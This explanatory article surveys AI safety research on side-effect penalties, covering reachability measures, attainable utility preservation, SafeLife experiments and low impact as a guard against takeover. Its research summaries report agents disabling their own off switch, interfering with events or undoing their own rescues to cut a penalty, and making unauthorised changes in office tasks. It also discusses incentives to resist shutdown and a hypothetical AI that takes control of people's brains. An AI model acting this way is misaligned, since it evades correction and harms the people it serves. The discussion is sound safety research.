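# Deciding which features of an environment an AI agent should avoid disturbing

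## What is a side effect, and how is one measured?

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task does not require. In the standard example, a robot carrying boxes across a room bumps into a vase on the shortest path and breaks it. The robot could have walked around the vase and lost a few seconds, so the breakage is a side effect. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so the broken eggs are a necessary effect of its task. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, used these two robots to distinguish side effects from necessary effects, and her team at the AI laboratory DeepMind built one of the best-known side-effect measures around that distinction.

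A designer who worries that a robot will break a vase can subtract points for breaking it. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot may cause many other kinds of disruption, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and no designer can list them all in advance. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the others, so an agent pursuing it may do major damage for a tiny gain on the task.

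### Task reward and environment reward

Most research on the problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. Each action takes the environment from one state to the next, and the agent then receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that collects as much reward as possible. If the reward leaves out the vase, the policy will not take it into account.

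*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward a designer really wants into two parts. The task reward covers the job itself, such as points for getting the box to the far wall. The environment reward covers how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the job is.

Designers find the task part fairly easy to write because the task is why they built the agent. The environment part is much larger and easier to forget. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people forget it because their surroundings already satisfy most of their preferences. Someone who asks a robot to go to the door does not think to mention the vase, because it is already unbroken, as they want it to be.

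Researchers often compare this difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. This is the problem of stating in logic what an action does without also having to state everything it does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. The two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour. Adding the missing information by hand requires a separate statement for nearly every pairing of an action with a property, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require almost 100,000 statements.

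Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by formalising a default assumption that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence that it doesn't. That solution does not carry over to side effects, because the frame problem is about what an action *will* leave unchanged, while the environment reward is about what it *should* leave unchanged. A robot might correctly predict that the vase will break and still have no reason to walk around it. A default preference for leaving things as they are unless the task needs them changed would help, and a side-effect penalty is an attempt to write that preference as a number. Lindner and colleagues call penalising large changes a coarse approximation of the environment reward. The approximation is reasonable only to the extent that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves.

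### The penalty and its strength

An early version appears in Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, who give the agent the goal $U = u - \mu R$: the value of the task, minus a scaling factor times a measure of impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the same idea at each time step $t$, so that the agent receives

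$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward the designer specified for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The action results in state $s_{t+1}$, and the designer measures disturbance against a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and the penalty strength $\beta$ determines how heavily that number counts against the task reward.

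The formula has no label for necessary effects, so the distinction has to come from comparing the penalty with the points lost by avoiding the effect. Suppose that finishing a task earns 50 points and each step loses 1, that the detour around the vase takes two extra steps, and that breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1, counted once. The robot does better by walking around the vase if the penalty strength is above 2, and the cook still does better by breaking the eggs if it is below 50. Any strength between 2 and 50 therefore gives the wanted behaviour in both cases. A flat prohibition could not do this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however much anybody wanted it.

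In real tasks, the designer does not know in advance which penalty strengths are too low or too high. If the strength is too low, the penalty changes nothing, and if it is too high, the agent gives up useful work. The designer can start high and lower the strength until the agent begins to act, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In their 2018 experiments, the DeepMind team tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. That is fair in a test of the method, but a designer who had such a measure outside a toy world would hardly need the penalty.

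Language-model agents show the same trade-off. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant one another favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. The DeepMind team illustrated this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world differs from the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. It did so with two of the three deviation measures tested. This is interference, which means departing from the default course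 of events for a purpose other than the task. The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the actual state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, since the customer would eat the sushi in that case too. But it can create an incentive for offsetting, which means undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline. In a second example, a vase on the belt will smash if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase would have smashed if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline instead compares the actual state with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is then penalized only once, and after the rescue the baseline includes an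 intact vase.

The first weakness of the stepwise version is that it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would have smashed even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent avoids the penalty. Designers can fix this by simulating the future from both states and comparing the results, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this fix fails. An agent has to leave the house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it, even though the owner wants it to offset the effect of opening the door.

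The same paper defines a formal test for interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy scores better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the side-effect term is left. The paper proves that its method, which runs the inaction baseline from the start of the episode, passes this test in environments without chance events. The method relies on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting, so the agent should keep receiving reward while the vase is intact, not just when it rescues the vase.

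Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear finishing point. They want the agent to undo what it did on the way to the goal, such as opening the door, but preserve what the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase. None of the existing baselines made that distinction. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define outside toy worlds, and it isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

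### The weights

The baseline settles which changes count against the agent. How much each one counts depends on the deviation measure. One simple choice is to ask how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state, but once the agent has done anything irreversible that measure is stuck at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add up losses over many separate things, using a general form that covers their own proposal and its main rival:

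$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

The letter $x$ stands for a "source of value", such as a vase, a file, a state the agent could still reach, or a goal it could still achieve. $V_x(s'_t)$ is the value of the baseline state with respect to $x$, and $V_x(s_t)$ is the value of the actual state, so a positive difference $V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)$ is a loss.

The function $f$ determines how the difference counts toward the penalty. One option counts losses and sets gains to zero. Another uses the absolute size of the difference, so the agent is penalized for improvements as well. The effects of this choice are hard to predict. In one test with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for every difference did not. But penalizing every difference also discourages changes that people would welcome.

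The remaining term, $w_x$, is the weight given to disturbing one feature relative to another. Relative reachability averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, so every state has the same weight, one divided by the number of states. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, and does the same with those goals.

A designer can't correct for equal weights by adjusting the penalty strength, because the strength governs how cautious the agent is overall, and only the ratios between weights determine what it is cautious about. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant for maximum output and pays a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions yield the same output, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other three tonnes of oxygen. With equal weights per tonne,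 the penalties are 1 and 3, so the system picks the poison. Raising the strength tenfold makes them 10 and 30, which leaves the choice unchanged. A high enough strength makes the system shut the plant down, but no strength makes it prefer the oxygen. A weight of 1 on poison and 0 on oxygen does.

Choosing the weights requires deciding which changes matter. Armstrong and Levinstein raised this problem in 2015, observing that every action changes the world in countless ways and that what people want from a careful AI is "no important impact". It matters little, for example, if the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. Their formula needed a definition of "important", and the weights are one way to supply it. In 2018 the DeepMind team acknowledged that people value some states far more than others and suggested learning a weight for each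 state from human feedback, but left this to later work. Tests of current AI agents have a similar gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent also made changes the user had not authorised, but the test does not grade how serious those changes were.

Weights may not be enough to fix the approach. A general penalty was appealing because it would spare designers from listing everything people care about, and a table of weights looks a lot like that list. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said that a side-effect measure probably has to take some account of human values to be useful, and that the weights are one place where those values could enter. She was unsure whether this would be any easier than teaching an agent human values outright, but she saw an advantage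 in having a separate low-impact term, since people could inspect it and understand what it rewards.

Conservation planning is a useful comparison because planners have to set weights of some kind. They never have the money or land to protect everything, so they have to rank things as different as a beetle, a wetland and a stretch of old forest. They have argued for decades about how to do this, including how to set conservation targets, the minimum amounts of each species or habitat that a plan aims to protect.

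## What happens when every feature counts equally?

A designer who does not want to choose weights can try to treat every change alike. The simplest attempt uses unreachability, which measures how hard it has become to return to the baseline state. Relative reachability refines this measure.

### Unreachability and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

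$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;\, y)}\big].$$

Here $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and the maximum picks the best policy for getting there. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes distant states less reachable than near ones. At 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If the factor is 1, distance stops mattering and reachability is simply the probability of ever arriving. The unreachability measure is then

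$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

When the baseline is the starting state, breaking one vase raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking more adds nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline helps a little, because the agent is penalized again for each further irreversible action. But a shove that topples a shelf of a hundred vases still gets the same penalty as a shove that topples one vase.

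Relative reachability replaces the single question about the baseline state with a question about every state in the environment:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\, \max\big\{0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big\}.$$

For each state $y$, the formula compares how reachable $y$ is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the agent's current state, and counts only losses in reachability. It sums these losses over the set of all states, $\mathcal{S}$, giving every state the same weight, $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

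In the DeepMind team's example, a room with two vases has four states, all reachable at the start: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Once the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks the other vase too, only one state is left and the penalty is 3/4. The measure also penalizes substitution, as when the second vase was going to break anyway and the agent breaks the first one and saves the second. Two states remain reachable either way, so a measure that only counted reachable states would give 0. Relative reachability gives 1/4, because the state in which only the second vase is broken was reachable from the baseline and no longer is.

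### The Box experiment

The team tested both measures in a small grid world called Box, in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, so without a further penalty it takes the shortest route and pushes the box into the corner.

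Each agent practised for 10,000 attempts, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all after that. The researchers repeated every condition 20 times and used the best of eight penalty strengths for each measure. They scaled the results so that 1 meant taking the safe route and 0 meant cornering the box. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, the same as no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both scored close to 1 with every baseline.

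Unreachability failed because the agent cannot restore the exact starting state even if it pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and no penalty strength can make the agent prefer the longer one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more because a box in the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

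This is good evidence that a measure needs to account for the size of a loss. It is weaker evidence for equal weights, because the change people would mind in this world was also the one that removed the most states. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) used the same world and a second one, in which the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth. One of its scoring rules gave the agent 1 point for being at the goal and deducted 2 for the side effect, whether that was cornering the box or bumping into the person. Equal deductions do no harm when each world contains only one side effect, but an agent that had to choose between the two would need different deductions.

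### Equal weight per state is not equal weight per feature

Suppose a room contains a vase, which is either whole or broken, and a box, which can be in any of 10 positions. One position is a corner that the box cannot leave. Ignoring the agent's position, the room has $2 \times 10 = 20$ states. At the start the vase is whole and the box is out of the corner, so the agent can reach all 20 states if distance doesn't matter.

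Breaking the vase removes the 10 states in which it is whole, for a penalty of 10/20, or 0.5. Cornering the box leaves only two states, with the vase whole or broken, so it removes 18 and the penalty is 0.9. The robot should therefore break the vase if that is the only way to keep the box out of the corner. The box counts for more because it has more positions than the vase has conditions, not because anyone decided it was worth more.

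The gap also depends on how finely the designer describes each object, though this makes no difference to the vase's owner. If the designer divides the floor into 100 squares instead of 10, the room has 200 states, and cornering the box removes 198 of them, for a penalty of 0.99. The penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5. In general, when a feature with $n$ conditions becomes stuck in one of them, the penalty is $1 - 1/n$. The designer could raise the vase's penalty by describing its remains in more detail. If it can break into any of nine patterns of shards, it has 10 conditions, and the penalty for breaking it is 0.9.

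Many similar objects expose another problem. A room with $k$ vases has $2^k$ states, and breaking $j$ of them leaves $2^{k-j}$ within reach, so the cost is

$$1 - \frac{2^{k-j}}{2^k} = 1 - 2^{-j}.$$

Under relative reachability, breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is almost exactly 1, only twice the penalty for breaking one. Unlike unreachability, relative reachability does penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but each vase after the first few adds very little.

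By the same arithmetic, the effects that a task requires reduce the penalty for side effects. Each egg that an agent breaks for an omelette is another object with two conditions, so breaking it halves the number of states still within reach. After ten eggs, only about a thousandth of the original states remain, and the penalty for breaking a vase is about a thousandth of what it would have been before.

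Nobody can calculate the measure exactly except in small worlds, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other, and a room with 30 vases has more than a billion states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest averaging over a set of representative states instead. Choosing that set also weights the features, because the agent isn't penalized for damage that doesn't make any of those states harder to reach. They also suggest giving partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. That requires a distance between states, so the designer would have to decide whether a room with a chipped vase is closer to the original than a room with a chair out of place.

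### Counting by the tonne

Equal weighting causes the same trouble when the unit is a quantity of material. In a chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, the system won't choose three tonnes of oxygen over one tonne of poison, however strong the penalty is. They also point out that a penalty on impact would discourage changes the system's owners want, such as capturing carbon dioxide with no downside while the system does its job. Counting only losses doesn't settle this, because someone still has to decide which changes are losses. The general formula for side-effect measures allows for such judgements in the values it compares, but Lindner and colleagues left open the problem of how to set those values.

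### SafeLife

Box has one object and one possible mistake. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much more complex test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Small disturbances can therefore spread a long way. The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares in "append" levels and for removing red cells in "prune" levels.

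Green patterns lie among the targets, and the agent neither gains nor loses anything by disturbing them. They are fragile, so a careless agent often destroys them permanently. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. If the agent walks through a yellow pattern, new cells soon fill in the damage. An agent that has to walk through either a green or a yellow pattern should therefore choose the yellow one.

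To measure the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the grid the agent leaves behind with the grid as it would have been without the agent. They run both forward for 1,000 steps and record how often each square holds a cell of a given colour. The side-effect score is the amount of moving needed to turn one record into the other, relative to how much there was to disturb. Moving a cell a short way counts for little, and a missing cell counts as 1. They report green and yellow cells separately and use the green score as the safety score.

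The agent never sees these scores in training. Wainwright and Eckersley also rule out any training penalty that singles out green cells, which they regard as cheating. They argue that a real designer cannot list the fragile things in advance, so the agent should work out for itself which changes are hard to reverse. The penalty therefore has to weight all colours equally, even though the safety score counts only green cells.

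Their own penalty was deliberately simple. The agent paid a fixed amount for each cell that differed from its starting condition and got the amount back if it restored the cell. Cells holding the agent or its goals were exempt. These are the averages for prune levels with spawners, over 100 levels that each agent played ten times:

| Penalty per changed cell | Share of available reward | Steps taken | Green damage | Yellow damage |
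|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Yellow patterns change at random, so their damage score is about 0.1 even if nobody touches them. Compared with that baseline, the agent with no penalty barely disturbed them. A penalty of 0.5 reduced green damage slightly but raised yellow damage to 0.91, because every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state and the agent spent nearly all its time clearing them away. At a penalty of 1.5, the agent stopped doing anything useful, so the yellow patterns were safe again.

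Equal weights were only part of the cause. The starting-state baseline penalized the agent for changes that the spawners made. An inaction baseline would have removed much of the incentive to prevent those changes, and so would a weight of zero on yellow cells. The experiment did not vary the baseline and the weights separately, so it cannot show how much of the damage each caused.

On levels without spawners, the simple penalty did better. On prune levels, a penalty of 1 cut green damage from 0.27 to 0.19 and the share of reward from 0.76 to 0.70. On append levels, it cut green damage from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of reward from 0.48 to 0.42. On navigation levels, however, where the agent only has to find the exit through moving patterns, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent and did not reduce green damage.

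### Later results on SafeLife

The 2019 agents were small neural networks trained from scratch, so their scores don't show what current AI systems can do. Researchers improved on these agents within a year. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compared attainable utility preservation with a penalty that counted every changed cell equally. The paper's version of attainable utility preservation used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network compressed each view of the grid into one number, and the agent lost reward for any action that changed how well it could increase that number.

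The biggest difference came on append levels with spawners. The agent with the equal penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Compared with an agent with no penalty, the agent using attainable utility preservation earned 111 per cent of the reward and caused 39 per cent of the side effects. On two of the three tasks without spawners, however, the equal penalty protected the green cells better, though its agent earned less reward. On the third, both methods kept side effects low. Turner and colleagues explain that when nothing moves by itself, the number of changed cells, which the equal penalty counts, is closely related to damage to the green ones.

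They attribute the lower reward to how the equal penalty treats reversible changes. An agent may need to move a crate and put it back later. Attainable utility preservation penalizes this only slightly, because the agent keeps nearly all its options, while the equal penalty penalizes every cell that has changed in the meantime. It was also unclear why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, since earlier tests in small worlds had suggested the opposite. In his blog post *avoiding side effects in complex environments*, Turner wondered why the method did so much better with spawners than on the prune task, which seemed easier. He remained somewhat pessimistic about using such penalties directly on highly capable AI.

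In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's penalty signal alone, then trained the working agent to earn reward without straying too far from what the safety agent would do. On prune levels with moving patterns, an agent with the ordinary penalty caused little damage but failed to learn the task, while agents guided by a safety agent learned it. A safety agent trained on one task could also guide a working agent on another without retraining. This method makes a penalty easier to use, but the safety agent still learns from whatever weights the penalty contains.

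Partnership on AI, the non-profit where Wainwright and Eckersley had developed SafeLife, ran a benchmark that combined reward, speed and side effects into a single score. A perfect agent would score close to 100 and an idle one 0. People with some practice scored in the low to mid 90s. Applying the formula to the 2019 figures for prune levels with spawners, with green damage as the side effect, gives about 23 for the agent with no penalty and 7 for the agent with a penalty of 0.5. *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, from October 2020, acknowledged that AI agents could not come close to the human standard. The organisation still required any training penalty to cover every type of cell, and warned entrants that such a penalty might lead agents to destroy the spawners.

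More training did not reliably make agents safer. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) trained two standard types of agent for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and tested each on 13,000 append levels. The least trained agent of one type collected 27 per cent of the available reward and had a side-effect score of 0.229. The most trained agent of the other type collected 70 per cent and had a score of 0.243. Agents did the most damage on levels where they earned a middling reward, perhaps because they only partly knew what to do.

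Burden and colleagues also noticed that an agent can score above 1, the score for destroying every green cell, by accidentally causing many new ones to grow. They remark that whether extra growth is worse than total destruction depends on what the cells represent and on one's moral philosophy. Their experiments appear to be among the last new results on SafeLife.

### Weights on states

Nobody appears to have published a version of relative reachability that learns a weight for each state from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018. Later methods have changed other parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts only negative changes, but still takes a plain average over its value functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting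 the penalty strength while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Adjusting the strength does not determine what matters, but the method also accepts arbitrary scoring functions, which a designer could use to specify it.

Learning the weights would also take more than asking people which states they like best. Suppose they prefer the room with every vase whole and put all the weight on that state. If it is also the baseline, the formula for relative reachability reduces to $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which is the unreachability measure, and breaking a hundred vases again gets the same penalty as breaking one. To make all $k$ vases count equally, the designer can put a weight of $1/k$ on each state in which exactly one vase is whole. Breaking $j$ vases then puts $j$ of those states out of reach and gets a penalty of $j/k$. But few people would say that a room with all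 but one vase broken is a state worth preserving. They would also have more than a billion states to rate for a room with 30 vases. Asking about each vase would take only 30 answers, if someone had first described the room in terms of vases.

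## Can a measure avoid choosing features?

Researchers who developed side-effect measures hoped that designers could protect a vase without having to include it in their description of the room. If an agent had a general reason to disturb as little as possible, nobody would need to list what to protect. *Low impact*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink, which could release self-replicating machines that paint the cars and then keep copying themselves. A low-impact agent would use a method that left less behind, even if its designer had never thought to forbid such machines.

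Lists of things to avoid tend to fail as an AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI asked to cure someone's cancer could do it by destroying every cell in her body. The designer can add a rule against killing people, but then needs another against imprisoning them, and more for every new thing the AI becomes able to do. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that people can put reliable values on only a small share of the world's possible states, and that ignoring the rest could be catastrophic. They conclude that designers need a blanket way of valuing the rest. Amodei and colleagues argue that people already find their surroundings fairly good, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This is a reason to expect a blanket rule to work.

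### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein's best-known proposal is nicknamed "twenty billion questions". The designer describes the world with a huge number of coarse variables in order to ignore the countless changes that don't matter. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average nighttime brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every variable has the same value in both.

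The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make this possible, the designer sends the starting signal through a noisy wire, which leaves a tiny chance that the signal fails. Let $X$ mean that the AI came on and $\neg X$ that it did not, and let $V_w$ be the full list of values in world $w$. The penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

For each possible list of values for the billions of variables, the AI estimates how likely that list is if the AI was turned on and if it was not. The penalty is the largest gap between the two estimates for any list. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs to estimate these probabilities.

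The largest gap can be tiny even when the two futures are entirely different. Suppose a million lists are equally likely with the AI off, and a completely different million are equally likely with it on. The futures have no lists in common, but no gap is larger than one in a million. Adding up all the gaps would give the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work too.

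The formula has no weights, but the designer still decides what counts by choosing the variables. A river can dry up without penalty if none of the variables depends on it. The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, which would reveal the AI's presence whatever it did, but it could include the electricity use of a whole county. The designer also has to decide how finely to record each variable. A five-millibar fall in air pressure counts as a different world if the list records pressure to the nearest millibar, but usually not if it records pressure to the nearest hundred.

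*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) concludes that a measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to humans. The paper discusses how using some natural description instead, such as the positions of all large objects, can go badly wrong. In its example, an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

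### Low impact and low side effects

Few people care how fast Jupiter's moon Io rotates, but Armstrong and Levinstein included its rotation speed in their list of variables because an AI would need enormous power to change it. The variables serve as tripwires, so the list should be broad and varied enough that no AI could gain great power without disturbing at least one of them.

Armstrong later used this to distinguish low impact from low side effects. Suppose an AI is working on a cure for cancer, and the surface of Venus becomes one degree warmer as a result. An AI designed for low side effects should accept this, since people would gladly accept a slightly warmer Venus in exchange for a cure. An AI designed for low impact should treat it as a disaster, because an AI that can warm a planet has escaped its limits. Both designs can use the same variables and the same weighted sum, but the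 low-side-effects design gives the temperature of Venus a tiny weight, while the low-impact design gives it a huge one.

Low impact and low side effects also use different baselines. A low-impact AI can match its baseline exactly by doing nothing. For low side effects, the designer might choose a baseline with no cancer and no terrible side effects, which the AI may be unable to reach. It then has to accept some deviations from the baseline to reduce others, and people might hate its choice. In Armstrong's example, the AI takes control of everyone's brain. The metal it puts in people's heads adds to its penalty, but it can then direct human behaviour to keep everything else close to the baseline.

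Choosing tripwires is mostly a question of physics and engineering, which makes low impact easier to specify. But if a robot had to break either a vase or a chair, the weights would not help it choose, because neither takes much power to break.

A list strict enough to prevent a takeover may also prevent useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that even news of an AI's action could spread and affect economic policy or the development of AI. They suggest making exceptions for the effects people want, which are easier to define than unwanted ones. In one scheme, an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Alice considers only what would happen if Bob were off. In that case the laser would miss, so she can give the right coordinate and still have a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Since both are on, the laser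 hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on, and someone still has to specify that deflecting the asteroid is an allowed effect.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of variables. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent loses reward for any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

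$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 8 points on one and 12 on the other after doing nothing. An action that changes these to 4 and 13 makes a total difference of 5. Dividing by 20, the sum of 8 and 12, gives 0.25, which the formula multiplies by the penalty strength $\beta$. Without the division, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten would also make the penalty ten times larger.

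Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. By default, the method used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that could plan nine steps ahead passed all five tests. An agent with no penalty failed the tests with the crate, the person and the off switch.

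Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to counting only losses. They expected it to pass all five if it used the same design choices as their own method. The tests are therefore weak evidence that a measure based on goals works better than one based on states.

It was more surprising that random goals worked at all. Five were enough in the world with the crate. Turner and colleagues explain that the ability to achieve one goal is often correlated with the ability to achieve others. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and damaging a factory's equipment interferes with making anything the equipment could produce. The affected goals may include one that the designer forgot to mention.

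*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* tested this idea by giving agents a new goal after ten steps. In the world with the crate, the agent that had been preserving its options did better than an ordinary agent on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In the world with the pacing person, it did better on only 493, or about half. The paper doesn't explain the difference. When the score included a deduction for bumping into the person, the option-preserving agent did far better. Avoiding the collision mattered very little for the average random goal but a great deal when the goal penalized it.

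Random goals also depend on how the designer describes the world. The earlier room has a vase that is whole or broken and a box with ten possible positions, one of them a corner it cannot leave. If the agent has plenty of time and can stay in the state with the highest reward, its success on a random goal depends on the best state it can reach. When it can reach $n$ states with random rewards between 0 and 1, the best is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. With the original 20 states, this average is 0.952. Breaking the vase leaves 10 states and lowers the average to 0.909, a loss of 0.043. Pushing the box into the corner instead leaves 2 states and lowers it to 0.667, a loss of 0.286.

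Cornering the box therefore counts six to seven times as much as breaking the vase, compared with less than twice as much under relative reachability. If the designer divides the floor into 100 squares, the loss from breaking the vase falls to 0.005 and the loss from cornering the box rises to 0.328. Cornering the box then counts more than sixty times as much, although nothing about the vase has changed.

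A designer can instead choose the goals by hand. But if nine of ten goals require moving the box and one requires an intact vase, pushing the box into a corner rules out nine goals, while breaking the vase rules out one. Even though the formula weights all ten goals equally, the vase counts a ninth as much as the box.

Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those tasks as the auxiliary goals when it moves on to a more ambitious job. The designer still has to think of vases, but doesn't have to list chipping a vase, hiding it and filling it with cement separately, because a goal that requires a usable vase covers all three.

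On SafeLife, where a neural network supplied the single auxiliary goal, the results varied by task. Turner and colleagues' agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as an agent with no penalty on the easiest building task, 63 per cent as many on a version with more green cells, and about three-quarters as many on the task of removing red cells. They also tried a goal based on a random combination of pixels from a picture of the grid. It cut side effects by 48 per cent on the task with spawners, but made no difference on the removal task. The agents faced the same levels in testing as in training. These differences suggest that the choice of goal still matters when it is left to chance or to what a network learned to preserve.

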